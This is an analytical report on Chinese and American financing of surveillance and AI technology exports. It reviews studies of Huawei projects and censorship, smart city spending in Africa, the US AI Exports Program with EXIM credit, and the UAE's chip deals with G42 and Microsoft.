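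The effect of these projects is hard to measure because the countries that got them are poorer, have larger populations and receive more Chinese aid than those that did not. A simple comparison would mix up Huawei's effect with those differences. Carter and Carter used generalised synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened in each country without the project.

Suppose a government received its first large Huawei project in 2010. The method identifies patterns in how censorship changed over the years among countries without projects, such as a general rise after a wave of protests. It then uses at least five years of data from before 2010 to estimate how closely this country followed each pattern, and projects its censorship score forward. If the projected score for 2015 is 0.5 and the actual score is 0.9, the estimated effect is 0.4. The overall result is the average of these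 effects across countries and years. The calculation also adjusts for protests, coups, elections, income and access to electricity.

The scores come from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate political conditions in each country. Carter and Carter chose four ratings and ran the analysis separately for autocracies and democracies. These are the estimates for countries that received at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets.

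| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

The average autocracy scores 0.94 for internet filtering and the average democracy −1.28, a gap of 2.22. An effect of 0.399 is 18 per cent of that gap. Carter and Carter put the increase in filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20 to 25 per cent of the gap, and in arrests at about 10 per cent. For filtering, only the largest projects fit the 20 to 25 per cent range. The effect is 13 per cent of the gap with a threshold of $250,000 and 22 per cent with a threshold of $10 million. The effects tend to build up after a year or two, as one would expect if engineers need time to install the equipment.

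Carter and Carter found "no clear or consistent" effect in democracies. That description fits shutdowns and arrests, where the estimates are negative and could easily be zero. It is less secure for social media monitoring, where the estimate for democracies is about half the one for autocracies, and both are so imprecise that the difference could be chance. Filtering also rose in democracies at the lowest threshold, by a small but statistically significant amount. In a further analysis, democracies with weak courts, media and civil society were more likely to monitor social media or shut down the internet after a Huawei project, so the protection seems to come from those institutions and not from elections alone.

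Carter and Carter call their evidence that Huawei's equipment caused the repression in autocracies "plausibly causal", and they tested several alternative explanations. The spread of internet access in general had no similar effect. Neither did Chinese development aid, arms or official finance, which suggests that the experts were not just giving countries worse ratings for being close to China. Freedom House's ratings showed the same pattern as V-Dem's.

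A change of policy is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. A president who decides in 2012 to silence critics may order the equipment and the arrests in the same year, and neither would show up in a projection based on earlier years. The repression would then follow the purchase without being caused by it, although the equipment might still make the repression more effective.

The comparison group is also flawed, because some of the countries counted as having no Huawei technology certainly had it. Carter and Carter cite a count of Huawei safe city systems in more than 100 countries by 2019, but AidData's records yield only 40 countries with projects of $250,000 or more. They argue that these missing systems make their estimates a lower bound, which is reasonable if the unrecorded systems had similar effects in similar countries.

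The study is good evidence that what a government does with Chinese network technology depends on its institutions. It is indirect evidence about safe city systems, because none of its four outcomes involves street cameras. A telephone network that can block websites helps a government to censor, but that is little evidence of whether police use face recognition at demonstrations.

### Why the two studies disagree

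Before estimating effects, Carter and Carter examined what predicts the value of the Huawei projects a country receives in a given year. A large population, low income per person and Chinese aid all predicted a higher value, but regime type had no predictive power. More of the projects went to autocracies once Indonesia was excluded, but the link with regime type disappeared after adjusting for the other factors. Beraja and colleagues, by contrast, found that regime type mattered and aid did not.

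The two studies measured different things.

| | Beraja and colleagues | Carter and Carter |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Surveillance AI from any company | Huawei projects, mostly communications |
| Records | Company announcements and press reports | Chinese development finance |
| Years | 2008–2021 | 2000–2017 |
| What they predict | Whether a country bought anything | Value of projects in each year |
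| Income | Total GDP | GDP per person |
| Chinese aid | Total received | Amount in the same year |

Carter and Carter themselves suggest that the technology is the explanation. Every government wants a telephone network, while face recognition appeals most to governments that want to watch their citizens. Beraja and colleagues' results partly support this, because they found no political tilt in China's other frontier exports. But China probably sells at least something in each of those customs categories to nearly every country, so a tilt would be hard to detect.

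The treatment of income may matter as much. Beraja and colleagues hold total GDP constant, but a large poor country and a small rich one can have the same GDP. If poorer buyers prefer Chinese suppliers for their low prices, and poorer countries are less often mature democracies, poverty could explain part of the 22-point tilt. The economists compared regime type with 167 other characteristics of importing countries and found it was among the strongest predictors. But they tested these one at a time, so the comparison does not show how much of the tilt would remain if income per person were held constant.

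The studies cover different years, which explains some of the gap. Carter and Carter's data end in 2017, and the tilt that Beraja and colleagues found up to that year is smaller and less certain. The studies also define instability differently. Carter and Carter found that coup attempts do not predict Huawei projects, but coup attempts are rare and a poor proxy for street protests.

The studies disagree about aid mainly because of the records they use. Carter and Carter's data include a Huawei project only if AidData lists it as Chinese development finance, so the countries that appear there are all ones that China gives or lends money to. Carter and Carter describe aid as a sign of a "preexisting relationship", but they measure it in the same year as the project, and the aid total may include the project itself. Some link between aid and Huawei projects was therefore almost certain to appear,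 and it is weak evidence that aid attracts technology deals.

A real effect of credit also might not show up in Beraja and colleagues' main results, which measure only whether a country bought any surveillance AI from China. A soft loan may lead a government to order 4,000 cameras when it would otherwise have bought 400, but both purchases would count the same.

### Eleven African countries

The March 2026 IDS report is the widest survey so far of smart city surveillance in Africa. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026) reports that 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion on these systems. Chinese companies supplied and financed most of them, although Korean, Israeli and American companies sold some too. Kenya was the third-largest spender, at $219 million, after Nigeria and Mauritius.

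The survey also covers Algeria, Egypt, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* lists reliance on Chinese loans, secret procurement and dependency on foreign suppliers among the recurring patterns. The loans are typically tied, as in the illustrative package Semafor took from the same researchers.

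The $2 billion figure is much less reliable than it sounds. The researchers found no figures for two of the 11 countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. They infer that the true total is certainly higher. That is very likely for surveillance spending as a whole, since governments hide much of it, but it is less clear for AI surveillance, because the two largest entries, for Nigeria and Mauritius, overstate what those governments have spent on it.

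An earlier study from the Institute of Development Studies makes China look less dominant. *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) found that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia were together spending $1 billion a year with companies from the United States, Britain, the European Union, Israel and China. The later study's figure is only $2 billion in total for 11 countries because it covers cameras and related systems in public places, while the 2023 study covers many kinds of digital surveillance. Chinese companies dominate the cameras, but African governments buy other surveillance tools from a wider range of countries.

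The 2026 survey has a more basic limit as evidence on finance. All 11 countries in it have the systems, so it offers no comparison with countries that don't. Most of the 11 borrowed to buy them, but the loans may have caused the purchases or may simply be the usual terms of sale.

### Local demand

Bulelani Jili, who wrote the DFRLab study of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa, emphasizes demand from African governments. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili counts 16 that use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations. Jili argues that China's diplomatic and commercial strategy matters, but that it meets an existing demand for affordable ways to deal with crime and poor infrastructure. Gagliardone similarly argues that Chinese companies have mostly helped African governments carry out their own plans.

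The statistics partly support this view. Carter and Carter found that Huawei projects go to populous, poorer countries, where one would expect demand for cheap equipment. Beraja and colleagues' results on unrest are less certain, but they suggest that some governments buy when they feel threatened, and Chinese lenders do not control when that happens. Individual cases also fit this view. Uganda and Kenya obtained their networks without a known loan from a Chinese state bank, and Serbia paid from its budget.

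These cases establish that subsidised credit is not necessary, but it may still make a difference because demand depends on price. A ministry may want a camera network for ten years and order one only when a bank offers a loan. Jili makes affordability part of the explanation and warns against accounts that "romanticize African volition" by ignoring the limits on what these governments can do. The argument from local demand is therefore a good answer to the claim that China pushes surveillance on unwilling customers, but it does not address the claim that cheap loans lead willing customers to buy.

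### The missing test

To find out, researchers would have to compare similar buyers with and without an offer of subsidised credit. They would also need to record purchases from every supplier, because with data on Chinese suppliers alone they could not tell whether the credit spread the technology or only changed who sold it. The invented figures below illustrate this for 100 cities with an offer and 100 similar cities without one.

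| Within five years | Offered credit | Not offered credit |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from a Chinese company | 30 | 10 |
| Bought from another company | 10 | 15 |
| Did not buy | 60 | 75 |

A study of Chinese sales alone would find that credit led to 20 extra systems. But the number of cities with a system rose by only 15, from 25 to 40, because the other five sales replaced sales by rival suppliers. With different numbers, all the extra Chinese sales could have replaced rivals' sales, and the loans would have caused no diffusion.

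The main difficulty is that credit is not offered at random. Governments that badly want cameras ask for loans, and banks prefer some borrowers to others. If the keenest governments get the credit, they will buy more than the rest even if the credit has no effect. Researchers could address this by studying periods when lending rose because of events in China. Carter and Carter describe two such periods. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Chinese government encouraged state companies to take on projects abroad to make up for weak demand at home. In 2014 and 2015, its Belt and Road infrastructure programme expanded into Africa, and those two years account for 36 per cent of the value of Huawei's recorded projects south of the Sahara. If credit causes adoption, surveillance purchases should have risen more in countries that already had close ties with Chinese lenders than in countries with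 similar income and crime levels that did not. Researchers would still need to account for the crisis's effect on buyers' budgets.

Much of the data exists. Parks and colleagues have recorded more than 30,000 projects that Chinese lenders and donors financed in 217 countries, including rich ones. Beraja and colleagues have a list of the deals, including those by non-Chinese companies. The 250 Chinese deals are few enough to match against the financing records by hand. This would at least show what share of them involved a Chinese loan, which nobody has published.

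Classifying the loans would take judgement, because a single purchase can mix subsidised and commercial finance. The Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks* reports that Ghana paid for 8,400 cameras with $200 million from China Eximbank and $35.5 million from the local arm of Barclays, a British bank. Information is scarcest on deals that never happened. Governments that turn down a loan, or ask for one and get no reply, would make the best comparison, but they seldom announce it.

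## The American programme to finance AI exports

In July 2025 the United States began to promote its AI industry abroad with credit and ready-made packages, much as China Eximbank and Huawei had done for camera networks. The American products are far more capable. A safe city system does a few fixed jobs, such as matching faces or reading number plates, while a data centre full of advanced chips can run or train AI models for almost any purpose, including surveillance. By early December 2026 the government had chosen 33 packages to promote, but it does not appear to have announced a loan for any of them.

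### From an executive order to 33 packages

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on 23 July 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*). The department announced the American AI Exports Program on 21 October, the last day allowed. It then asked for public comments by 28 November on questions such as which foreign markets to target and how to judge proposals (Federal Register, 2025).

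The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes the two kinds of consortium the department settled on in March 2026. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies that can supply everything from chips to applications. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one deal and supplies only what that deal needs.

Companies submitted 78 applications to form pre-set consortia during the application period from 1 April to 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times as many as the department had expected. Officials also worried that they had too few staff for the growing workload (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026)).

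The department had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, which implied decisions by late September. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reports. The other 45 applications may have failed or still be under review. On-demand consortia could apply from 30 November.

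An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The programme is therefore now called the American SI Exports Program, though the renaming did not make its products more powerful.

### What a package must contain

A full-stack AI package is a single offer covering chips and data centres, data, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules for each layer. The rules exclude companies based in or controlled from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

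| Layer | Examples | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, cloud services | At least 51 per cent American content by value is presumed enough |
| Data | Collection, cleaning and labelling | No members from countries of concern |
| Models | Large general models or specialised ones | Owner at least 51 per cent American, with some exceptions |
| Security | Protection of models and data | No members from countries of concern |
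| Applications | Software for hospitals, armies or ministries | No members from countries of concern |

The American content rule resembles that of the Chinese export insurer Sinosure, which generally wanted 60 per cent Chinese content. But Sinosure counted the whole contract, while the Commerce Department counts only the hardware and can approve a package that falls short. The department may need that flexibility, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

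Foreign companies can join a consortium, but an American company has to lead it. A foreign company may be the main hardware supplier or provide its own closed model only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its home country. A French company could supply a closed model for France but not for Morocco. A consortium can include a foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, if an American company adapts, installs and supports it, unless the developer is from a country of concern. This rule excludes Chinese open-weight models even when an American company would run them.

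Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one of the 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on the company's cloud system, manages data with its Informatica software, and combines Salesforce's models with those of other companies. Customers would use AI agents built on its Agentforce platform.

A consortium must offer all five layers, but a customer can buy fewer, and the department does not require a discount for buying all five. A full-stack package is therefore a bundled deal only if the seller or a public lender offers better terms for buying all the layers together.

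### What the government offers a consortium

American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu". A designated consortium may also get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licence applications and priority when the department refers projects to federal lenders. Officials decide which of these benefits each consortium receives, and designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer.

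This makes designation worth much less than Huawei's offer to Islamabad, which came with a tied loan. The American call for proposals does not require a foreign government to drop its tender, but it does not require a tender either, so a ministry could still pick a package from the menu without comparing prices.

### From ExportAI to ExportSI

The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) is the country's export credit agency, a public body that lends, guarantees or insures so that foreigners can buy American exports. Before the AI export programme began, Congress had told EXIM to finance more exports in fields where American companies compete with China, including AI. When the programme began, EXIM promised to support it with all its financing tools (EXIM (2025)).

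On 21 May 2026 the bank launched a dedicated initiative called ExportAI, which it said could unlock "potentially billions in financing" (EXIM (2026)). It renamed the initiative ExportSI after the September order. There are three main kinds of support:

- With a direct loan, EXIM lends to the foreign buyer, as China Eximbank does with its buyer's credits.
- With a guarantee, a commercial bank lends and EXIM promises to repay it if the borrower defaults.
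- With insurance, an exporter or its bank pays EXIM a premium and can claim if the buyer fails to pay.

All three are tied to American exports. The initiative offers insurance and guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for longer ones.

The main change is that EXIM will finance more foreign content. For example, a $400 million data centre order might include $240 million of American content and $80 million of foreign content that qualifies under the new rules. EXIM could support $240 million if it counted only the American content, but adding the eligible foreign content raises that to $320 million, a third more. EXIM puts the gain at over $80 million, or roughly one-third, apparently for a sample deal it does not describe.

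These easier terms apply to exports that the Commerce Department has designated, so designation can increase both the size of a loan and the chance of getting one. Exporters can also replace detailed certificates of origin with a simpler statement, which saves time but gives the bank less evidence to catch an exporter who overstates the American share.

### The licence and the loan

Even with a loan, the seller needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export chips to many destinations, and BIS can refuse the sale or attach conditions to it. The order of the loan and licence decisions follows from the law and ordinary lending practice; neither the call for proposals nor EXIM's description of ExportSI specifies it.

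EXIM may lend only if it has a reasonable assurance of repayment. A company that plans to repay its loan by renting out computing power can't do so if its chips never arrive. The bank and the buyer can negotiate while BIS considers the licence application, but a careful lender would not pay the supplier until the licence was granted. A long delay can make a financing offer expire, so priority review at BIS is valuable to a consortium.

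A new US rule changed which chip sales need an export licence in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restored licence requirements for groups of countries that include China and the Gulf states. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will divert chips. Sales to other destinations also need a licence if the data centre would provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. For many other countries, a consortium may need no licence for its chips.

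The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. A Brazilian company that had ordered chips without needing a licence could suddenly have needed one, perhaps after borrowing for the building to house them. American companies operating in the five added countries are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. This makes it easier for a Malaysian ministry to rent computing power from an American company's local data centre than to own chips.

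### Announced sums and actual loans

The $100 billion often cited in accounts of the programme is the amount EXIM has left to lend under its legal limit. In September 2025 the bank could lend another $100.2 billion before reaching its $135 billion ceiling, according to *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the programme. None of this lending capacity is reserved for AI, and EXIM's chairman has said he plans to use it for critical minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas.

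The institute wants EXIM and another federal lender, the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), to set aside about $75 billion between them for AI exports. DFC can invest up to $205 billion over six years but has never committed more than $12 billion in one year, so it may not invest the full amount.

EXIM's authority to make new loans was also due to expire at the end of 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* says renewal could raise the bank's limit to $205 billion. DFC's limit is also $205 billion, so the article may have confused the two.

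The largest recent announcement is for Qatar. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, which it valued at tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026)). The agreement permits sales but is not an order for chips, and the department did not mention any EXIM loan. Qatar can afford the chips without a loan, but it needed Washington's permission to buy them.

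| Announcement | What it commits the US government to |
|---|---|
| $100.2 billion of unused EXIM capacity | No AI spending, since it is a limit for exports of every kind |
| "Potentially billions" through ExportAI | No fixed sum |
| 33 designated consortia | Promotion and priority treatment, with no guaranteed loan |
| Up to 300,000 chips for Qatar | Export permission, subject to security conditions |

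EXIM names no completed loan in its description of ExportSI, and none seems to have become public by early December 2026. The interest rates and repayment periods are also unknown. Without them, nobody can calculate a grant element or say whether the American offer is more generous than a Chinese one.

### Replacing Chinese AI

The programme's stated aims are to strengthen American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The America First Policy Institute argues that the companies with the most users and developers will win the market, because other companies then build products that work with theirs. It points to the phone maker Transsion, which put models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba on its phones in 2025. The institute concludes that over 40 per cent of Africa's smartphone users now use Chinese AI by default.

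Transsion's market share overstates how many people use Chinese models on its phones, because older phones may not have the models and some owners may not use the assistant. Still, the phones show how a Chinese model can reach millions of people without a loan to any government, and an American package sold to a ministry would do little to change that.

According to the call for proposals, the strongest applications will generally be for markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. American finance would do little to spread AI in these markets unless the American system was much more capable than the Chinese one, or the buyer could not have afforded either without the loan. The department can also approve packages for other markets.

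A buyer that replaces a Chinese supplier with an American one may only exchange one dependency for another. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised partners a "sovereign AI stack" when applications opened, but in the same statement called America the "indispensable engine" of secure AI (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026)). The institute says more directly that it hopes exports will create a "technology moat", which would make it harder for customers to switch suppliers. It cites as a model CUDA, the Nvidia software on which many AI tools rely.

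A buyer would also depend on decisions in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rules could face new licence requirements or import restrictions. Chips already in a data centre would keep working, but the owner might struggle to replace or add to them. In Qatar, up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips are for American-operated data centres, leaving the national AI company with at most a third of the total if the full number is delivered.

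Buyers can partly protect themselves by taking only some of the layers, hiring a local company for maintenance and choosing an open-weight model that they can keep running if the supplier leaves. None of the published rules requires a consortium to offer these protections, so a government would have to negotiate for them.

### Subsidies and public risk

Some of the companies leading the consortia are among the richest in the world and already sell abroad. Salesforce says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the programme as a foreign policy tool instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If a sale would have happened without a public loan, the loan raises the seller's profit or lowers the buyer's costs but does not increase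 exports.

The America First Policy Institute has almost the opposite complaint, that the incentives are too weak to persuade large companies to take part. The 78 applications suggest that companies are interested, but applying requires little of them and doesn't commit them to taking part. The institute also cites research finding that each dollar of EXIM finance led to $4.50 in extra American exports. This is good evidence that export credit can create sales that would not otherwise happen, but the finding is for exporters in general, and Microsoft has much less trouble finding finance than a small manufacturer.

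The risk to American taxpayers depends on terms that EXIM has not published. Suppose it lends $320 million for a data centre and the buyer repays the principal in ten equal yearly instalments. After five years the buyer still owes $160 million, and newer chips may have made its equipment uncompetitive. If the buyer then defaults, EXIM bears the loss and can recover little of it by selling the old chips. A shorter loan would reduce this risk. A guarantee from the treasury of the buyer's country would too, but it would pass the risk to that country's taxpayers, as in Mauritius.

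EXIM says it will keep its usual lending standards for AI, and it can refuse a weak borrower. The pressure to lend will be strongest where a Chinese bank is offering money to the same customer, because a refusal could lose the sale to China.

### Rules on how buyers use the systems

The call for proposals contains no human rights test and no specific restriction on surveillance. Officials judge whether an application meets the programme's requirements, advances the executive order's aims, protects national security and follows suitable cybersecurity standards. Each consortium must describe its privacy and security measures, but their stated purpose is to secure the software and AI systems. Police could still use a well-secured system to run face recognition on peaceful demonstrators.

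The national security review considers who will use the technology and for what. But a pre-set consortium can be designated before it has a customer, and the call allows for applicants not yet knowing the end users. The closest check on a particular buyer therefore comes later, when BIS considers a licence. If a sale needs no licence, that check may never happen, although general bans on certain users and uses still apply.

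EXIM's charter allows the president to have the bank refuse credit on human rights grounds if this would clearly advance American policy. The president does not have to use this power, and it has no effect on a customer who pays cash.

The conditions announced for Qatar cover physical security, remote access and checks on the data centres' customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. They are stricter than any known conditions in the Chinese camera deals, but they mainly protect the United States from losing control of its chips. The published summary contains no rule on what Qatar's own government may do with the chips.

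The programme is more open about exporting norms than Huawei was in Serbia. William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary in charge of it, wants the world's AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values". The clearest examples so far are cybersecurity standards, which applicants must address in their proposals. The America First Policy Institute says that diplomatic support for a consortium may also include discouraging "burdensome" regulation abroad. American diplomats could then argue against strict limits on face recognition that a country is considering while offering it a package.

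## The Emirates and Huawei's customers: advanced computing offered as a package

One of the largest American AI packages abroad began before the export programme and did not need a public loan. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 gained access to American technology and accepted conditions on how it used that technology and on its suppliers. Huawei has tried to sell a rival package of its own Ascend AI chips, cloud services and Chinese AI models, but far less is known about its sales.

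### Who paid whom

Chinese banks lent money to the buyers of police cameras. In the UAE, Microsoft instead bought a $1.5 billion stake in its customer G42. G42 does not have to repay the money, and Microsoft gains or loses as the value of its stake changes. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also joined G42's board.

The investment is a small part of the $15.2 billion that Microsoft says it will spend in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. About $10.1 billion is for data centres and their equipment, and $3.6 billion for running costs and the cost of goods sold. Most of the money therefore goes into Microsoft's own business, which rents computing power and AI models to Emirati customers.

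Money also flows from the UAE to the United States. In a framework agreed with Washington in May 2025, the UAE promised to match its domestic AI investment with investment in American data centres. It reaffirmed that promise when the United States eased its export rules in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Funds in the region have also reportedly discussed joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026).

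This is close to the reverse of vendor financing, because the buyer is investing in the seller's industry. Like Qatar, the UAE needed American permission more than credit, and investment was part of what it offered in return.

### What G42 had to accept

The 2024 deal came with a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the contract is between two companies, Microsoft and G42, which drafted it in consultation with both governments. It requires the companies to meet American standards on physical and computer security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers.

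CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42* gives more specific terms, citing The New York Times. G42 would stop using Huawei's telecommunications equipment, let Microsoft audit its use of technology and ask permission before sharing that technology with others. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, reports that removing Huawei was a large part of the deal's appeal in Washington.

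The 2025 framework added a much larger project, a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity. G42 builds the campus and operates it with American companies. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power is reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. The two governments also promised to strengthen "know your customer" checks, which establish who is renting a provider's computers. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report.

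### From licences to a list of approved buyers

The United States first licensed chips for Microsoft's own data centres, then licensed them for G42, and finally dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved buyers.

| Approval | Recipient | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s |
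| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies | No licence needed and no limit stated |

Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* says the second approval nearly triples Microsoft's computing power in the country. By Microsoft's figures, the increase is nearly fourfold, from the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips to 81,900. G42's approval, for 35,000 of the much newer GB300 chips, was larger still. Even if each GB300 did the work of only three A100s, G42's chips would exceed everything Microsoft had received licences for.

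The November 2025 approval, which covered the same number of chips for the Saudi company Humain, depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS, the export control bureau, said it would monitor compliance.

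The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list, and the general bans on certain users and uses still apply. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, so the tighter American rules of November 2026 may have changed little for those on the list.

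G42 and Core42 are on the list only temporarily. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and they will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a summary by the law firm Skadden, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), gives the deadline as 10 April, but the published rule gives 6 April. The rule does not specify what becoming an American company involves. If G42 only has to register in the United States, it would come more firmly under American law, but Sheikh Tahnoun could still control it.

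### What was running by late 2026

Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* cites the UAE's ambassador to Washington as saying that the country received the first batch of chips under the 2025 agreement in May 2026. The newsletter also repeats reports that the agreement allows 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The governments have not published that quota, which would be an upper limit on imports.

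*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that two buildings on the campus, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete by 8 December 2026. That is 4 per cent of the planned campus and a fifth of its first phase, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE. A completed building may not yet have all its chips. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in 2025 would need about a third of that power.

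The rest of the campus may differ greatly from the original plan. During the war that began in February 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the authorities were revising it, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials have considered building some facilities underground and putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Using more sites would make the network harder to destroy but would also give inspectors more places to visit.

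Microsoft's own data centres, which were in use before the campus, offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with open-source models. Microsoft estimates that 59.4 per cent of people in the UAE use generative AI, the highest share of any country it measured. The company has an interest in showing strong demand, and many of those people may use services hosted elsewhere.

### Who checks, and what they can withdraw

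Someone could move the chips to a forbidden buyer, or a forbidden customer could use them over the internet while they stay in Abu Dhabi. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports critics' fears that computing power in the UAE could be rented to China. BIS has an export control officer in the country, and an inspector can count the chips and compare them with delivery records. Finding out who uses them requires customer records and logs of the computers' activity.

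Part of that work falls to Microsoft, which has the right to audit G42. Microsoft owns shares in G42, so it could lose money by exposing a serious breach. But it could lose far more if it hid one and the US government stopped its exports, so it has a strong reason to take the checks seriously. The results would be more convincing if either government published them. The 2026 rule does not repeat the security and reporting requirements attached to G42's 2025 approval, though G42's earlier commitments may still bind it.

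What an American supplier or official can take back depends on who owns the equipment and where the model runs:

- Microsoft can suspend a customer that uses a closed model on its servers, and the customer loses the model immediately.
- The US government can let G42's approval expire or refuse later licences, which would stop new chips but not those already in G42's buildings.
- If G42 runs a downloaded model on its own chips, an American company can withdraw updates and technical help but not the model.

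American control is therefore strongest over the data centres that American companies own and operate, which would receive four-fifths of the chips under the reported quota. But these data centres are in the Emirates, whose government could seize them in a serious dispute with Washington. It would then have to run them without the suppliers' engineers or new parts.

### American rules or an Emirati capability?

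Supporters of the package can point to changes in G42's behaviour. It agreed to give up Huawei equipment, accepted audits by an American company and may become an American company itself. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the 2025 approvals as a precedent for how the United States should regulate AI exports. This export of norms is easier to document than anything in Serbia, because the rules are in contracts and American regulations. The rules mainly concern the security of the technology and who gets it. The announced conditions do not limit what Emirati police or soldiers may do with AI.

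Critics answer that the UAE has gained a strategic capability and still has its own aims. Freifeld (2026) notes in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, which coordinate limits on sensitive technology. A former Commerce Department official told her that the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration. Officials could object to individual shipments to G42 when each one needed a licence.

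Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reported concerns about technology reaching China. She also said the Emirati royal behind G42 and the investment company MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump's family. In the July rule, the US government promises to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. These dealings create a conflict of interest, but their existence does not prove that they influenced the rule.

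Both sides are partly right. The United States had the most influence while G42 was waiting for its first chips, and used it to remove a Chinese supplier. It then relaxed its controls within eight months of G42's first large approval. BIS justified this mainly by the military partnership and the UAE's help in the war with Iran. It also praised the country's export controls, but cited no audit of G42. Military help is a reason to reward an ally, but it is weak evidence of who is using the computers.

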